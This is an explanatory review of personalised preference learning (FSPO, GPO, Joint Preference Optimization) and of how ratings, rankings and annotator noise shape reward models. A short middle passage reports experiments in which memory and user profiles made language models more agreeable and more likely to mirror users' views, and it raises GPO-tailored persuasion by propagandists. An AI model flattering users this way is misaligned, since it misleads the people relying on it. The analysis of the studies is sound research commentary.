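Like GPO, FSPO trains on many people so that it can adapt to a new one from a few examples. But FSPO trains the language model itself, with no separate network. The model receives a person's earlier choices between pairs of responses, followed by a new request, and training makes it more likely to write the kind of response that person prefers. Zhao and colleagues had suggested a step in this direction, starting GPO from a pretrained language model to give it more knowledge of the world. FSPO can also have the model write a description of the person based on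 the earlier choices, then use that description when it answers.

Real preferences are hard to collect in large numbers, so Singh and colleagues had language models generate more than a million preferences for invented people. Responses from the model trained on this data with FSPO beat those from unpersonalised models 87% of the time with invented people and 70% with real people, where 50% would mean no difference.

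The human study is much better evidence than GPO's scores that a few choices can steer what a model writes. But it concerns individuals and everyday requests, such as ideas for a new hobby. Singh and colleagues chose general questions instead of the values and controversies that earlier work had studied, so their result may not apply to a group's views on immigration or religion. Another weakness is that training on many invented people could teach a model stereotypes. One starting persona in the paper is a young woman from Asia who enjoys local festivals and often wears traditional clothes. Still, the 70% win rate suggests that the model also learned something that real people found useful.

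### Whether the text would serve the group

A model that writes what a group prefers could still harm the group's members. In the GPO paper's ethics statement, Zhao, Dang and Grover write that the method can align a model with a group's preferences even if those preferences are harmful, and that its outputs may reflect biased or offensive preferences in the data. The training objective does nothing to discourage this. They add that fitting a model to a group may make it less helpful or less harmless, but they did not measure either effect. In related work they cite, prompting a model to speak like a particular persona could make its output more toxic, depending on the persona.

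The ethics statement also warns that people could use tailored responses to persuade members of a group, or to show them how to do something unethical. A propagandist could write many versions of a message and keep the one GPO predicts the group will like best, which is the same best-of-n procedure used for a helpful chatbot. The group would not have to cooperate, because pollsters already publish the kind of answers GPO needs.

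Predicting a group's answers can lead to harm even when no one intends it. If a chatbot treated every Hindu user as very worried about climate change, the group's most common answer, it would be wrong about 34.5% of them. Zhao and colleagues point out that averages can hide a group that a base model serves badly. The same is true of GPO, which did much worse on the climate question for Jewish respondents than for people who did not finish high school.

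Chatbots that remember their users can adapt to a person without going through a group. In April 2025 CNET published *Gen AI Chatbots Are Starting to Remember You. Should You Let Them?*, which UCLA Samueli lists among Grover's press coverage. Companies advertise memory as a benefit. Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) quotes OpenAI's promise that "the more you use it, the more useful it becomes", and warns that personalisation may insulate people from the truth.

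Experiments with five language models give some support to this worry. According to MIT LIDS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, the context of earlier interactions made four of the five more agreeable, and a condensed profile of the user in the model's memory had the largest effect. The models mirrored users' views more only when they could accurately infer them from the conversation. GPO makes such inferences from a few answers, so a more accurate version could make a chatbot better at telling people what they already believe.

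## Ratings, rankings and comparisons across prompts

GPO could in principle learn from ratings of single responses or from comparisons between two, but the two kinds of judgement do not always favour the same response. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) measured how often they differ.

Under the ratings protocol, annotators score one response at a time from 1 to 7. Under the rankings protocol, they see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one or call them equal. To compare the protocols, the team converted ratings into rankings, so a response rated 5 beats one rated 4, and two responses rated 5 tie.

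The responses came from Alpaca-7B, which also served as a base model in the GPO experiments. GPT-3.5 judged 42,000 pairs under both protocols, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, judged 500. The protocols gave different verdicts in 58% of the AI comparisons and 59.4% of the human ones. (These figures follow the paper's tables. Its introduction swaps them.)

### Ties, noise and real disagreement

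The tables also show what kind of disagreement this was.

| Verdicts under the two protocols | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie under one protocol only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| *Agreement expected by chance* | *33%* | *38%* |

The last row shows how often the verdicts would match if the protocols were unrelated but each kept its own share of ties and wins. Actual agreement is only slightly higher. Most of the disagreement comes from ties, though, and reversals are much rarer than the headline figures suggest.

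Some of these ties come from the design of the study. People ranking responses saw an instruction on the tie button to use it sparingly, while people rating them could produce a tie without knowing it, by giving two responses the same score. GPT-3.5 had no tie option when it ranked. The team asked it to compare each pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and recorded a tie if its choice changed. Ties made up 47.1% of its rankings, and they reflect sensitivity to order more than a judgment that the responses were equally good.

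Agreement is still weak when ties are excluded. When both protocols produced a winner, the two winners matched 66% of the time for people and 62% for GPT-3.5, compared with 50% by chance.

The human comparison changed the people as well as the protocol, because 13 people gave the ratings and a different 13 gave the rankings. People often disagree even when they use the same protocol. When Bansal and colleagues compared one person's rankings with the majority of three others, agreement was 62.7%, counting half a point whenever only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, the ratings and rankings in the table agree 40.6 + 45/2 = 63.1% of the time. Changing both the protocol and the people therefore caused about as much disagreement as changing the people alone. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the table combines three people's judgements on each side, which should make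 the results steadier than one person's judgements.

People often change their preference when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who repeated a comparison in a second session preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. In the 2023 study, the two protocols also tended to disagree more when the responses had closer ratings. The average gap in human ratings was 1.58 points when both protocols favored the same response and 1.28 when they favored opposite ones.

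But noise is probably not the whole explanation. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that followed a long list of rules. The raters gave one response 4, 4 and 5, and gave the other 2, 1 and 2 because it broke more of the rules. Yet two of three rankers preferred the second response, one of them because it made a riddle of the task and the first was "kind of boring in comparison". Raters seem to have checked the response against the instructions, while this ranker noticed what set the two apart. (The abstract describes the opposite pattern, with raters favouring dense responses and rankers favouring accuracy.)

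A better test has the same people use both protocols. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings both ways. Agreement between the experts' orderings was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, where 1 means identical orderings. Comparisons still produced more agreement when the team equalised the number of judgements. Ratings, however, put the paintings on a common scale, which comparisons alone could not do. This is stronger evidence of a protocol effect than the 59.4% figure, although results for paintings may not carry over to chatbot responses.

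### Training with one protocol and testing with the other

Bansal and colleagues next asked whether the choice of protocol affects the final model. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its rankings. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca generated 64 responses, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Judges then compared the selected responses with those from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the team calculated the win rate, counting a tie as half a win.

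When people judged by rankings, Alpaca's win rate without selection was 33.9%. Selection trained on ratings raised it by 5.3 points, and selection trained on rankings raised it by 11.2. When people judged by ratings, the gains were 5 points for selection trained on ratings and 4.3 for selection trained on rankings. The team calls this evaluation inconsistency, meaning that the model trained on a given type of feedback does better when people judge by the same type.

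The human data do not establish the second half of this claim. The difference between 5 and 4.3 points is about four prompts out of 553, and the standard error of a single win rate can be as large as 2.1 points. The 5.9-point lead under rankings is more substantial, at about two standard errors even on cautious assumptions. The human results do show that an apparent advantage for rankings-trained selection largely disappeared when the judges used ratings.

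Other versions of the experiment, with GPT-3.5 as the judge, give stronger support for a true reversal. The table shows the rankings-trained system's lead over the ratings-trained one, in percentage points.

| Experiment | Judge | Lead under rankings | Lead under ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64, main experiment | People | +5.9 | −0.7 |
| Best-of-64, different reward model | GPT-3.5 | +3.4 | −5.7 |
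| Alpaca fine-tuned on the selected responses | GPT-3.5 | +1.3 | −1.0 |

The signs of the differences are consistent, but the differences in the last row are again within noise. GPT-3.5 supplied the judgements for both training and testing, so a reward model could have learned tendencies in GPT-3.5's judgements under each protocol and done better in the test because the same tendencies were present there.

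Rankings are not necessarily better than ratings for evaluating a model. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing their content. This reversed AI judges' preferences in about 35% of cases when they compared two responses, but in only 9% when they scored each alone. When two responses followed the instructions equally well, the judges called a tie in at most 7.3% of comparisons, but gave both the same score at least 84.6% of the time when scoring them separately. Comparisons can reveal small real differences, but they can also lead judges to prefer one response because of irrelevant differences. The study did not test human judges.

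### Joint Preference Optimization

Ordinary rankings only compare responses to the same prompt. For *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna, Grover (the last author) and colleagues (2025) also collected joint preferences, in which the two responses may answer different prompts. An annotator might compare advice about a scratching dog with a reply to a request for chili recipes, and decide which better answers its prompt. Their training method, Joint Preference Optimization (JPO), was called DOVE in the first version of the paper (Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues, 2024).

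JPO extends DPO, which trains a language model directly on comparisons. Both methods start from a reference model and keep a fixed copy of it. Write p_θ for the model in training and p_ref for the copy, and let

d(y | x) = log [p_θ(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)]

This is how much training has changed the log probability of response y to prompt x. If y_w is the chosen response and y_l the rejected one, then

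DPO loss = −average of log σ(β[d(y_w | x) − d(y_l | x)])

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model, and β is a constant that affects how far the model moves from the reference. Lowering the loss makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. JPO replaces the probability of a response given its prompt with the joint probability of the prompt and response:

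JPO loss = −average of log σ(β[d(x_w, y_w) − d(x_l, y_l)])

The paper omits the minus sign from both formulas, although it describes training as minimising them. Without the sign, training would favour the rejected response.

A joint probability is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the response given that prompt, so d(x, y) = d(y | x) + d(x). The expression in the JPO brackets therefore splits into two parts:

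[d(y_w | x_w) − d(y_l | x_l)] + [d(x_w) − d(x_l)]

If the prompts are the same, the second part is zero and JPO becomes DPO. If they differ, the second part rewards the model for making the chosen response's prompt more likely and the other prompt less likely. It is odd to train a model to do this, since users write the prompts.

The effect could be large. If β = 0.1 and the model has learned nothing about the responses, the first part is zero and the loss is 0.69. If the model then makes each token of a 200-token chosen prompt about 5% more likely, and each token of an equally long rejected prompt about 5% less likely, d(x_w) is about 10 and d(x_l) about −10. The loss falls to 0.13 although the responses are no better, and improving them can then reduce it only slightly.

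Bansal and colleagues describe the prompt terms as a correction factor, but none of their ablations removes them. They also cite Relative Preference Optimization, which compares responses across prompts without such terms, but do not test against it. It is therefore unclear whether the terms help, hurt or mostly average out.

### Whether reversals show that preferences depend on context

The team used Reddit posts with summaries, and requests from Anthropic's Helpful dataset. They first collected ordinary rankings, then randomly chose one response to each prompt and paired it with a response to another prompt. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) supplied about 50,000 judgements of both kinds, and people supplied 2,000.

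When both responses had won their original comparisons, or both had lost, annotators still preferred one 71% of the time. Ordinary rankings do not capture this preference, because they compare each response only with its original rival.

When one response had won earlier and the other had lost, annotators preferred the earlier winner in 52% of cases and the earlier loser in 19%, and rated the two as tied in the rest. Reversals were somewhat more common among people (about 22%) than with ChatGPT (14% to 18%). Bansal and colleagues take these results to mean that annotators' preferences depend on the context of the comparison.

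But a single fixed scale would also produce reversals. Suppose the responses to one prompt deserve scores of 3 and 2, and those to another deserve 6 and 5. The 3 wins its comparison and the 5 loses because it was paired with a 6, yet anyone comparing the 3 with the 5 should prefer the 5.

We can also estimate how often this should happen. If four responses, two to each prompt, get independent scores from the same distribution, the loser from one prompt beats the winner from the other only if its prompt has the two highest scores. The chance of that is 1 in 6, or about 17%. Among the joint comparisons with a winner, the observed share was 19/71, or about 27%. Some prompts are easier to answer well than others, which pushes the expected share above 17%, and so does noise. Two people agreed on only 62% of joint judgements about summaries and 68.8% about the Helpful dataset. (The text gives the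 average as 68%, but these two figures average 65.4%.)

Evidence that preferences depend on context would have to be inconsistent with every fixed scale. Suppose A and B are responses to one prompt, and C and D are responses to another. If a person reliably prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, no set of scores can fit those preferences. The team does not report a test for such loops. JPO could not represent them either, because its loss gives each prompt-response pair one implied score, whatever the pair is compared with. According to *Reviving The Classics* (2025), comparisons across prompts are possible if and only if people judge by such a common score.

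### What JPO gained

The team trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, and had ChatGPT compare its responses to 500 new prompts with the responses humans had preferred in the datasets. The main JPO model learned from both ordinary and joint judgements. KTO, another alternative, learns from single responses labelled good or bad.

| Method | Win rate, Reddit summaries | Win rate, Helpful |
|---|---|---|
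| Before preference training | 43.8% | 57.4% |
| DPO | 67.7% | 71.7% |
| KTO | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| JPO | 72.9% | 75.0% |

JPO beat DPO by 5.2 and 3.3 points. JPO was trained on about twice as many judgements as DPO, but with the same number, half of them joint, it still led by 4.2 points on summaries. Results varied between training runs, and JPO's worst run on summaries (68.7%) was below DPO's best (69.4%). KTO came within 1.5 points of JPO on summaries, so joint judgements may not be necessary for much of the improvement over DPO there.

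Training on joint judgements alone gave 71.7% on summaries. The 2024 version also reports 69% on the Helpful dataset, below DPO's score, but the 2025 version reports only the result for summaries. Joint judgements seem to work better as an addition to ordinary rankings than as a replacement.

ChatGPT both supplied the training preferences and judged the results. The win rates therefore show that JPO fits ChatGPT's preferences better than DPO does, and there was no human evaluation to check whether people would agree.

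JPO also beat DPO by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval2, a broader benchmark, but the team collected no new joint judgements for this test. They paired winning responses from an existing dataset with losing responses to other prompts and assumed that the winners would still be preferred. In their own data, this was true only 52% of the time.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) provides better evidence that comparisons across prompts help. On two datasets and with six base models, reward models trained on such comparisons outperformed those trained on same-prompt comparisons. The benefit was larger when the responses to each prompt were more similar. This fits the fixed-scale explanation, since a response to a different prompt can provide a clearer contrast.

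Comparable scores also have uses beyond best-of-n, which only needs to order responses to one prompt. A developer who wants to block every response below a certain score needs that score to mean the same thing for every prompt. *WildReward* (2026) notes that benchmarks for reward models mostly test the order within a prompt, so they can miss when scores aren't comparable across prompts.

### Collecting a group's preferences

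Neither of Grover's studies of feedback protocols compares demographic groups, but the results matter for GPO because a difference in how two groups answer can be mistaken for a difference in their preferences.

One group may rate any acceptable response a 6 while another rates it a 4. Comparisons avoid this problem, but noise can distort them. Suppose each person has a steady preference but picks the other response 20% of the time. Two judgements by the same person then match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, the rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. If 90% of a group truly prefers A, the expected share of votes for A is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. Surveying more members makes the estimate of that share more precise but does not bring it closer to 90%. A careful group and a careless one with identical preferences would therefore give GPO different targets.

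Developers can estimate this noise by asking some people the same question twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for repeats in existing data. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 1 to 100, the same person's ratings of near-identical items differed by at least 15 points in about 20% of pairs. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In a second dataset, on harmful prompts, demographic traits explained little about which annotators were inconsistent, so noise alone is less likely to create large differences between groups there.

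Repeating a question does not always reveal that people interpret it differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another, and both can apply their meaning consistently. If two groups read the word differently, GPO would learn the difference as a preference, even though a clearer question might fix the problem.

Joint preferences need only one response per prompt, which Bansal and colleagues suggest could help with languages that have little data. Someone must still choose sensible pairs to compare. The team gives the example of pairing a question about cooking fried rice with one about stealing a neighbour's wifi, which is difficult because annotators may judge the request instead of the response. This problem could be worse across groups that disagree about which requests are acceptable.

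Joint preferences also leave out how much an improvement matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that same-prompt comparisons cannot always identify the best model, because correcting dangerous medical advice and correcting a spelling mistake each count as one win. Asking which response better answers its own prompt does not fully solve this, since a perfect answer to a trivial question may tie with a perfect answer to a medical one. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five people how much they would pay for each improvement and collected more than 25,000 judgements. This took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison.

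Money would be hard to use for comparing groups, because richer people can offer more for everything. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by the standard deviation of that person's amounts. This removes differences in wealth, but also any real difference in how much people care overall. That is acceptable for their purpose of serving a single developer's preferences, but a developer choosing between two groups would need another way to decide whose preferences should count for more.
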